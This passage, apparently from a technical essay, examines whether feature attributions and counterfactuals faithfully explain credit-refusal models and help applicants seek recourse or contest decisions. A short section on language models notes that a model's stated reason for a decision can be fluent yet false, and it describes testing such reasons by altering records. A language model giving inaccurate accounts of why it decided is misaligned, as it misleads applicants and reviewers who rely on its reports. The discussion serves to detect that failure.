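In one of Luzio's examples, from FICO's home equity data, a declined applicant had revolving balances at 81% of the limit, and the approved person used for comparison had none. Their log odds of approval differed by 2.734, and the method assigned 2.260 of this to revolving balances, from 75 trees. But changing only the balances improved the applicant's log odds by 1.110. The order of the smaller factors also depends on the measure. The age of the oldest account (0.197) ranks ahead of the average account age (0.182) by leaf values, but when each is changed alone, the average account age (0.291) ranks ahead of the age of the oldest account (0.081).

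The method is attractive because anyone can check the arithmetic without running the model. In 2,060 cases, an independent program given only the tables recovered the gaps to within rounding error. Luzio designed the method mainly to advise applicants on what to change, and has not tested whether compliance staff find the tables useful.

The total is correct here, but its division among the features depends on how the trees arrange their splits. Suppose a single tree reproduces the credit model and splits on D first. That split separates Applicant A from a person with no missed payment, low utilisation and an older file, so the missed payment gets the whole gap of 3.5 and utilisation gets nothing. A tree that splits on U first can give every applicant the same score as the first tree does, but then utilisation gets the whole 3.5. A model with hundreds of trees will usually mix these arrangements,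 so the division is less extreme but still depends on them. With either tree, baseline Shapley values are 2.0 for the missed payment and 1.5 for utilisation, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

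## Whether attributions describe what the model does

People value attributions that add up exactly to the gap between two scores, as Luzio's tables do, that stay the same when recomputed, and that agree with other methods. An attribution can have all three properties and still mislead someone about how the model would respond to a change.

### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a model has a single feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Here are the outputs of two such models:

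| Value of the feature | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

Models P and Q each have one feature and an average output of 1. When the feature equals 1, both models output 3, which is 2 above the average. Any method whose attributions sum to that difference therefore gives the feature an attribution of 2 in both models. The calculation is exact, so repeating it gives the same result. But increasing the feature from 1 to 2 lowers P's output by 3 and raises Q's by 1.

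Two models can also respond identically to a change in an input and have different attributions. If a model outputs 9, 3 and 0 at the values 0, 1 and 2, its output falls by 3 between 1 and 2, as P's does, but its average output is 4, so its attribution at 1 is −1.

The attribution of 2 correctly measures how far the output is from its average, not how the output would change.

Constraining a model so that increasing a feature can move the score in only one direction fixes the direction of the response but not its size. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and one model outputs 0, 3 and 3 for them while another outputs −1, 3 and 4. Both models give the feature an attribution of 1 when its value is 1, but increasing it to 2 leaves the first model's score unchanged and raises the second's by 1.

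### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result that covers every complete and linear attribution method. A method is complete, or efficient, if its attributions sum to the gap. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

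The theorem also makes two assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some reference records lie outside the range of changes that the reader cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

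Now suppose a reader has to decide which of two behaviours a model has near someone's record, such as rising or falling with the feature, and sees only the feature's attribution. Let the sensitivity be the reader's lowest chance of being right among all models with one behaviour, and the specificity the lowest chance among all models with the other. Then, whatever rule the reader uses,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

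A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already has a sum of 1.

The three-value example contains the main idea of the proof. If P's outputs at 1 and 2 stay fixed and its output at 0 is c, the attribution at 1 is 2 − c/3. The same change to Q gives (2 − c)/3. Either model can therefore be given any attribution at 1 by choosing c, without affecting what happens between 1 and 2. Bilodeau and colleagues do the same for continuous features by adjusting the model outside the range of interest.

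Later papers sometimes misdescribe the theorem. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents it as a proof that no attribution method can be both complete and linear, but SHAP is both.

The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, and attributions may better describe a model trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over simple models. One family is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in about 30% of these models.

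They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. In 20 test records, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the model's response and identified the features with unusually large responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, a smoothed version of them, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

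The test of direction was harsh because it counted a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. This is unreliable even for a linear model, since the sign of an attribution also depends on whether the person is above or below the average, as with Y for Applicant A. A careful reader would allow for that. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its baseline was the minimum of every feature, which no record in the data can be below, than when it was the mean, as would be expected if part of the failure came from how the sign was read. The experiments are therefore better evidence against a common misreading than against attributions that are read carefully. The theorem applies to careful readers too, because it holds even if they know the record and the references.

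Attributions are still useful for describing the difference between a score and its reference. In a linear model, a reader can also recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For very small changes in the inputs, the gradient, where it exists, correctly describes the effect on the score.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered records. Two extra runs reveal everything about P or Q. The number of runs needed grows quickly when many features can change together. In one of their examples, a user with ten features wants to know whether a 5% change in them can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such a response over 90% of the time with no false alarms. A lender checking the effect of one or two reasons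 for one applicant needs far fewer runs.

### Decisive features with no attribution

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticise Shapley values. In this approach, an explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and whether relevant ones can have values of zero.

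Both can happen in a model with two yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 alone guarantees it. Learning x₁ first lowers the expected output from the average of 1.5 to 1, while learning x₁ after x₂ raises it from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0. Learning x₂ first lowers the expected output by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ has a Shapley value of −0.5. Ranking the features by absolute Shapley value therefore puts x₂ above x₁, even though x₁ alone determines this output and x₂ is irrelevant to it.

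Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, stresses that earlier criticism focused on tools that only approximate Shapley values. The paper criticizes the exact values, so better software would not solve the problem.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the value function measures the expected output, which x₂ does affect when x₁ is unknown, so the dummy axiom does not require x₂ to get zero. One can also keep the Shapley formula but use a value function that equals 1 for sets of features that guarantee the output and 0 for all others. Then x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want.

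This reply defends the formula but not the usual practice, since SHAP software uses averages. Anyone who reads the software's output as a list of what determined a decision can be wrong. The logical approach also has a limitation, since it treats a feature as either relevant or not. For Applicant A's refusal, the only minimal set is the missed payment and high utilisation together, and it does not rank one above the other.

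### Measures of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if what it says about the model is true, but an attribution does not specify exactly what it says. Shanklin and colleagues put eight published measures of faithfulness into a common form and sort them into three groups:

- Some compare the attributions with actual changes in the score. "Explanation infidelity" multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, adds up the results, and squares the difference between this prediction and the actual change.
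- Some measure how far the score moves when the named features change. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the score after someone removes them.
- Others measure whether the named features are enough. "Sufficiency" is the drop in the score when only those features remain.

For the move from 1 to 2, the attribution of 2 predicts that the output will rise by 2. The infidelity is (−3 − 2)² = 25 for model P and (1 − 2)² = 1 for model Q.

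Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example of a refusal with four factors can illustrate this. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log odds, but only when they occur together, and late payments add 3. Suppose the notice can give only one reason. High utilisation is the better reason by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the log odds by 4 and removing late payments lowers them by only 3. Late payments are the better reason by sufficiency, because they still add 3 when no other factor remains, whereas high utilisation alone adds nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify a measure by what the explanation is for.

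They also show that one measure automatically favors the procedure of Nair and colleagues, which names the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values. The measure resets random sets of factors to the reference and correlates the resulting drop in the score with the share of the notice's reasons in each set. With the right weights on the sets, no other notice of the same length can do better, so a lender could not use this measure as an independent test of the procedure.

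### Tests on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, by FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess (2023), reports the most detailed public tests of explanation tools for US credit notices. The researchers trained several models on credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They treated a predicted probability of default above 10% as a refusal and selected 3,000 credit card applicants above that threshold. Five companies supplied four reasons for each refusal, and the researchers also tested four open-source tools.

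They ran two tests. In the neighbour test, they found another applicant with values as similar as possible on the four named features and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something other than the four features probably mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four random features.

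| Source of the four features | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Applicants accepted after the changes, complex models | Applicants accepted after the changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

Lower figures are better in the neighbour test, and higher figures are better in the perturbation test. For the complex models, which had hundreds of features, the SHAP tools in the table clearly beat random choice on both tests. They also beat a harder comparison, in which Blattner and Spiess changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. LIME did little better than chance on these models, and changes based on it sometimes raised the predicted risk.

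LIME's poor result may be partly due to how the tools ranked features. At least two of the three LIME tools made the easily avoided mistake of ranking by absolute value, so they could name a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. SHAP tools that did the same also did worse on the complex models, with 15% to 24% of neighbours accepted. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the perturbation test, as one might expect from a method that estimates local sensitivities.

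An explanation can do well on the neighbour test even if it cites a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a tool explained Applicant A's refusal by the missed payment and W, the recent card application that usually matches utilisation but is not an input to the credit model. The lender would accept only about 6% of people who share both, which is as low as the figure for the worst of the four SHAP tools in the table. The perturbation test would reveal the error, because changing W does not affect the score.

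Even the best tool's changes led to acceptance for only 15% of applicants scored by the complex models. Its reasons could still be true, because many applicants were far from the cutoff and each of several hundred features has a small effect. But four true reasons can fail to explain most of a large gap between an applicant's score and the cutoff.

Blattner and Spiess had no record of the correct reasons, so they could compare tools only with one another and with the random and correlated features. Their data provider also hid some feature names, so they could not test the step from features to reason codes. The tests therefore support the claim that some tools find features that matter to the model, but not the claim that the resulting notices are accurate.

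Newer tests also find partial success. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks whether attributions track the model's response to changes, and averages results over many similarly accurate models. On California house prices, the rank correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical measurements, it was only 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. Random attributions would score about zero, so these carry some information, but on the wine data they would often rank features in the wrong order.

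Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a similar check on the language model GPT-2 by intervening on 116 of its internal features. Global SHAP values for their two classifiers correlated with the size of the effects (0.26 and 0.28) but not significantly with their direction, which is unsurprising because the global values are averages of signed values. The linear classifier's weights, which measure sensitivity, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

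### Agreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly judged disagreement by differences in the top features, their order or their signs. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

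The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some people. Disagreement was generally greater on German credit data, which has 20 features compared with seven in the COMPAS data, and tended to increase with model complexity. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

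Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with smoothed gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair are sensitivities and the second pair are closer to allocations, so a difference between them does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

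Data scientists had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, they either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Respondents chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting the assumptions behind each attribution, such as the value function and the reference, so that readers can tell whether two methods measure the same thing.

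Blattner and Spiess found substantial disagreement even among the tools that did best on their tests. For the complex models, pairs of the four leading SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 reasons out of four. Grouping features by the kind of information they contain raised this average to 2.3. For the logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 2.7. Using broad reason codes in a notice would therefore remove some, but not all, of the differences between tools.

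Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an attribution is correct. Every complete method gives the same attribution of 2 for models P and Q, but none shows which way the output will move. People can deliberately deceive explanation tools, so a plausible attribution does not prove how a model works.

### Stability across reruns and retrained models

The same tool can give different reasons for the same refusal. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a high-confidence refusal by a model trained on German credit data. In one run of SHAP, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, current account and credit history.

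Each run compared the applicant with a different random sample of 100 reference records. The researchers repeated the calculation with five samples on four datasets and found that the top features changed throughout, even when the model was confident. Drawing new reference records generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did on the two datasets with about 45,000 records, but less on two datasets with fewer than 1,000. Small changes in the attribution values sometimes reordered the features, so a low average difference could hide a change in the leading reason.

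A lender could get the same answer every time by fixing the sample, but this would only make an arbitrary result repeatable. Replacing the sample with a few representative clusters of records made the runs more consistent, but the results could be far from those obtained with all the training records as references. Using more reference records is better but takes a lot of computing time. One set of explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor.

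Retraining raises a different problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it follows the order of importance in each model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking of the features has to change between the two models, so it cannot be stable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof of this in the language Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio could swap places as the leading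 feature in about half of retrained models.

The conclusion that a notice citing income as the main reason would be "a coin flip" is misleading if it suggests that the notice is wrong. A lender uses one particular model to refuse an applicant, and US law requires the notice to give the factors which that model actually scored. If a retrained model relies on the debt-to-income ratio instead, its reasons should change. This instability is a better argument against treating either feature as the true cause of default, or as a permanent part of the lender's policy, than against the notice itself.

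Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 models and reporting near-equal features as tied. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support. If a lender used the average to explain an individual refusal, the explanation would include at least 24 models that played no part in the decision, unless the lender had also averaged the models' scores to make it.

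*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) finds that in models of credit card default in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks from one model to another, while the ranks of those in the middle varied more. The first reason on a notice with four reasons is therefore likely to be more stable than the last.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can make a decision and then write a reason for it. The reason is another output of the model, and the model can write it without calculating what affected the decision. Unlike additive attributions, the reason has no sum to check against the model's output, and it may be false even if it is fluent and plausible.

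An analyst can test a language model's stated reason in the same way as an attribution, by changing the record. Suppose the model refuses Applicant A and cites a missed payment. The analyst removes the missed payment and asks for a new decision, several times if the answers vary. If the refusals continue at the same rate, the missed payment made no difference on its own, though it could still be one of several grounds that were each sufficient for refusal.

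The analyst should also change facts that the stated reason leaves out, such as the applicant's name or address. If this changes the decision, the reason was incomplete, even if the missed payment also mattered. Asking the model whether it considered the address is a poor substitute, because its answer would also need to be verified.

An explanation is easier to check when a language model only puts into words the reasons that another method has selected, as Upstart plans to do for its notices. A reviewer can then compare the text with the selected features and their values. This checks only the wording, so the reviewer still needs to test the selected features against the model that made the decision.

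## Whether stated reasons help people change or contest a decision

A refused applicant who accepts the decision may want to know what to change before applying again, while one who thinks it was wrong needs grounds for challenging it. Lenders often take their reason codes from attributions, which may not help either applicant.

Applicant E has a recent missed payment, high utilisation and a young credit file (D = U = Y = 1), and therefore a score of 1.0. Compared with someone who has none of these, E's attributions are 2.0 for D, 1.5 for U and 0.5 for Y, so a notice could list all three as reasons. But correcting them one at a time has very different results:

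| Change to E's record | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Older credit file | 0.5 | decline |
| Low utilisation | −1.0 | approve |
| No recent missed payment | −1.5 | approve |

The young file did raise E's score, so the reason is true. Acting on it alone would still leave E without a loan.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

The last two rows are counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define these as statements of how a score would have changed if certain variables had been different and the rest had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. They look for the smallest change that produces the desired result, and they want such statements to help people understand, contest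 and change decisions.

There may be several such changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be many, from necessary reasons, which may not exist. For Applicant E, low utilisation and a clean payment record are each sufficient for approval, so neither is necessary.

A counterfactual may also require something impossible, such as being younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. To find it, they solve

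minimise cost(a; x) subject to decision(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where a is a change to the record x, and A(x) contains only the changes open to that person. Age is fixed, for example, and people can gain a PhD but not lose one. For linear models, their software either finds the cheapest change or proves that none exists. An ordinary search that finds nothing leaves open whether it missed something.

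Ustun and colleagues tested logistic regressions on 30,000 credit card customers. A stronger penalty on the models' weights barely affected accuracy, but it left some people with no recourse. Among the others, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. The people without recourse were stuck because one feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a record of recent defaults. D in the credit model is a feature of this kind. E cannot undo the missed payment, but it will eventually stop being recent.

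The training data also affected the cost of recourse. When the researchers left out people under 35, the median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on everyone. Some of the changes their software found were strange advice, and the list for one 28-year-old included raising card utilisation from 35.89% to 36.63%.

### How often attributions name a change that works

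In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measure how useful each feature is for recourse. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that feature, along with any resulting changes to other features, that lead to approval. For Applicant E, utilisation scores 1 and file age scores 0.

They trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused applicant. The results for logistic regression, as shares of all refused applicants, were:

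| Dataset | Could win approval by changing one feature | SHAP named such a feature | LIME named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations listed no feature that could reverse the refusal by itself. This figure understates SHAP's performance, because 59% of refused applicants had no such feature. Of all refused applicants, 22.2% could not get approval at all, and 36.8% had to change at least two features together. Among those whom a single change could help, SHAP listed a suitable feature for 55%. The measure also does not count a notice as helpful if it lists two features that a person must change together.

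In the German dataset, almost three-quarters of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one feature, and SHAP did not name that feature for any of them. Only nine of the dataset's 36 features can change. Restricting SHAP to those nine raised the share of useful explanations to 34.9%, less than half of what was possible.

Naming the right feature may not be enough to help an applicant get approved either. In a boosted tree model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this applicant at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could be approved only by earning at least 581 less. Constraining the model so that increasing a given feature can move the score in only one direction would prevent both cases.

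Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by their responsiveness scores, which measure how likely a change in a feature is to reverse the decision, and withholding reasons from people whose refusals cannot change. The scores would make good additional advice, but they cannot replace the principal reasons that US law requires. Withholding reasons would also hurt someone whose refusal cannot change but was based on a mistake in the record.

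Even methods designed to provide recourse often recommend changes that a person cannot make. Luzio tested several methods by undoing every such change. On the home equity data, the success rate of one method, NICE, fell from 97.8% to 37.2%. Methods that change only a few features were affected most, since undoing one of three changes usually makes the plan fail. In Luzio's own example of a recommendation, the applicant would have to raise the average age of their accounts from 38 to 74 months, which would mean waiting three years.

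### When several reasons are each enough

Applicant E needs to fix only one of two problems, the missed payment or the high utilisation. In many rule-based systems, an applicant must fix every problem, because any one broken rule is enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States whose assets are over the limit and who also own a suitable home. A language model explains the refusal by citing the assets, which is true. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

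In general, acting on one complete reason for a refusal can reverse the decision only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. Arunkumar V checked seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by acting on any single reason. Every possible combination of facts counts equally in these percentages, so they do not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

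Arunkumar V also collected explanations from 20 language models. Of these, 17,859 gave at least one complete, true reason for a refusal that had several. In 37% of those, no change to the cited facts alone would have reversed the refusal. Checking whether the reasons were true was no better than chance at finding these explanations. Asking a strong language model whether acting on the explanation would work did find them, so a lender that wants its notices to be useful should test for that separately. Listing every reason also helps, so Regulation B's ban on omitting a principal reason has some practical value for recourse, even though it concerns accuracy.

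### From a feature to an action

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that both kinds of explanation highlight a few features and omit the rest. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations help people.

Changing a feature doesn't always correspond to a clear action, because an action that changes one feature may also change others. Someone told to increase their income might take a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, which may also be in the model. If the explanation didn't mention length of employment, they could do as advised and still be turned down. Actions can also help in unexpected ways. If Applicant E waits, the credit file gets older and the missed payment becomes less recent.

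Another assumption is that the data provide a common scale for comparing changes in different features. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes are for that person. The percentiles that Ustun and colleagues use have the same weakness, because by default a one-percentile change counts as equally difficult for every feature.

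Explanations also don't account for the rest of a person's life. Advice to stay in a job might help with a loan application, but it would be bad for someone who needs the better health insurance another employer offers.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in one direction, and gives only a yes or no. Applicant E's score after paying down the card would be −1.0, just below the cutoff of −0.9. If the lender lowered the cutoff to −1.1 in the meantime, it would refuse E again. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise and require the lender to approve anyone who makes the stated change. Real lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could explain how to qualify for its most profitable loan, and the applicant might never learn what a cheaper one required.

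A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade the applicant's privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They also warn against replacing principal reasons with counterfactuals. The easiest change might be to a minor feature, and an applicant told only about that feature would not learn that the decision depended mainly on something they could not change.

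Most of this evidence comes from altering records and rerunning models. It shows what would happen if people followed the advice, not whether they understand it or try to follow it. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports a study in which people read 32 scenarios about bank customers and chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to each customer, so it measures what readers prefer on someone else's behalf. Barocas and colleagues call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation, including long-term data on how refused applicants later succeeded.

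### Contesting a decision: errors somewhere nearby

Contesting a decision, unlike seeking recourse, involves questioning whether the decision was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods provide only weak grounds for overturning a decision.

Their first premise is that lenders should live up to their own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay but can't know in advance who will, so it approves people whose estimated probability of repayment is above some threshold. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the applicant's true probability of repayment, given their features, is above the threshold and the lender's estimate is not.

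The second premise is that an error about a similar person does not show that the decision about this one was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. But the model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Three kinds of explanation then reveal real errors without undermining the decision they explain:

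- The model refuses someone at 0.2, and a counterfactual shows that it would approve them at 0.26. If such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong. Here it is the approval.
- For someone at 0.6, LIME gives x a negative weight, although a higher x really means a better chance of repayment. The estimates nearby must be wrong, but every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is correct.
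- An anchor is a rule that keeps the model's decision nearly constant in a neighbourhood. For someone at 0.55, the rule is that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. A reader who knows that people below 0.5 should not get loans can tell that some approvals are wrong, but the one at 0.55 is right.

They also found a case in the German credit data where a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Approving only the larger request is suspicious, but perhaps the tree should have refused both. The tree also performed poorly. It classified 68% of applicants correctly, which is less accurate than approving everyone, since 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks.

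### Three stronger grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues then propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 100 models that the data support equally well, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This does not mean that a refusal by the lender's model has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right decision, all 70 models that refuse are right. The disagreement does show that the outcome depended on arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, which seems a good reason to review the decision. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be making the same mistake.

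The second is wrong data. The decision was wrong if the model is right when it has correct inputs, the applicant can prove that an input was wrong, and the correct value reverses the decision. A lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute the first condition. If the lender recorded Applicant A's utilisation as high by mistake, the corrected score is −1.5 and A should get the loan. If it wrongly recorded Applicant E's file as young, the corrected score is 0.5 and the refusal stands. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants try a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether a correction changes the decision.

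The third is evidence that the model did not use, such as proof that a payment was late because of a bank's error. They support this with a theorem that decisions based on more information are wrong no more often on average, provided the predictions are optimal. The theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. For example, if 100 people each have a 28% risk of default, the example lender would approve them all, because its limit is about 29%, and on average 28 of these decisions would be wrong. If new evidence then divides the group into 50 people with a 26% risk and 50 with a 30% risk, the lender refuses the second half. On average, 13 approved people now default and 35 refused people would have repaid, so 48 decisions are wrong. The lender still benefits by its own standards, because a limit of 29% implies that a default costs about 2.5 times as much as a lost good loan.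 The argument therefore holds if mistakes are weighted by their cost, but extra evidence does not always reduce the number of mistaken refusals.

### What it takes to start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use a lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if the applicant has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the request for 1,382 is useful evidence because it shows a serious possibility of error that someone should investigate, even though it does not show that the applicant deserved the loan. The second premise of Freiesleben and colleagues is still true, but it limits only what an explanation can achieve without a review.

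Discrimination is another exception. Huang and Grote consider it sufficient grounds for a challenge if a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. But applicants may struggle to get the counterfactual they need. A model might reject someone who is neither white nor male, and still reject them if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of changes to five yes/no characteristics takes 31 counterfactuals, and an employer that chooses which ones to disclose can withhold the damaging ones.

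Explanations can also help people find the stronger kinds of evidence. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual helps him identify his thalassemia as the extra fact to present, although he needs some medical knowledge to see why it matters.

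### How a plain reason can expose a wrong record

A stated reason can help an applicant find a mistake even if it is useless as advice. Shanklin and colleagues count correcting errors among the purposes of US notices, and this requires much less from an explanation than recourse does. If Applicant A has paid off the card and the notice cites a high balance, A can dispute the balance. The notice doesn't need an attribution, a direction or a recommended change, as long as it names the right factor clearly enough. This is a good argument against judging reason codes only by whether acting on them leads to approval.

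Huang and Grote accept that explanations can work this way but doubt that they do so reliably. In their fictional example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank gives her a counterfactual, telling her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, and she calculates that hers is already lower, she has found an error. But the bank might instead give her a counterfactual about something else, such as her deposit, and she would learn nothing about the ratio. A list of principal reasons is somewhat safer, since the bank cannot omit a factor that counted heavily against her. The bank could still list the ratio without the figure it recorded, and Aisha would not know whether that figure differs from hers.

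Huang and Grote's simpler solution is to show applicants the data and ask them to confirm it. For other kinds of error, they recommend letting people test several of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Lenders would have to limit the number of tests to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy. In the three-feature credit model, for example, eight tests would reveal every decision the lender could make.

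## Using a model that can be read directly

If the lender published its three-feature formula, Applicant A could calculate the score, the decision and the effect of any change without help. Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for this, instead of building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original.
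2. An explanation that does not match everywhere is wrong about some inputs, so people cannot fully trust it.
3. For many problems with tabular data and meaningful features, a readable model predicts about as well as a complex one.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

The first two steps work well against surrogates. Rudin points out that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of cases, and a reader may not know which ones. The lender can find out by running both on each record. But even an accurate surrogate can use a feature that the model never receives, as with W in the credit example. Rudin's example is a surrogate that uses race to approximate a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history.

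Many explanations state a fact about the model rather than imitate it. For example, "With a low card balance, your score would have been −1.5" is exactly true of the credit model, although nobody could reconstruct the formula from it. Such statements are incomplete but not false, so Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" does not apply to them.

Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations can leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that a classifier responds to, but for one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute". This is a fair criticism of some methods, but a notice with four reasons also leaves out most of a readable model with fifteen features. With the readable model, however, a reviewer can check the four reasons against the whole formula.

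### Additive models with pairwise terms

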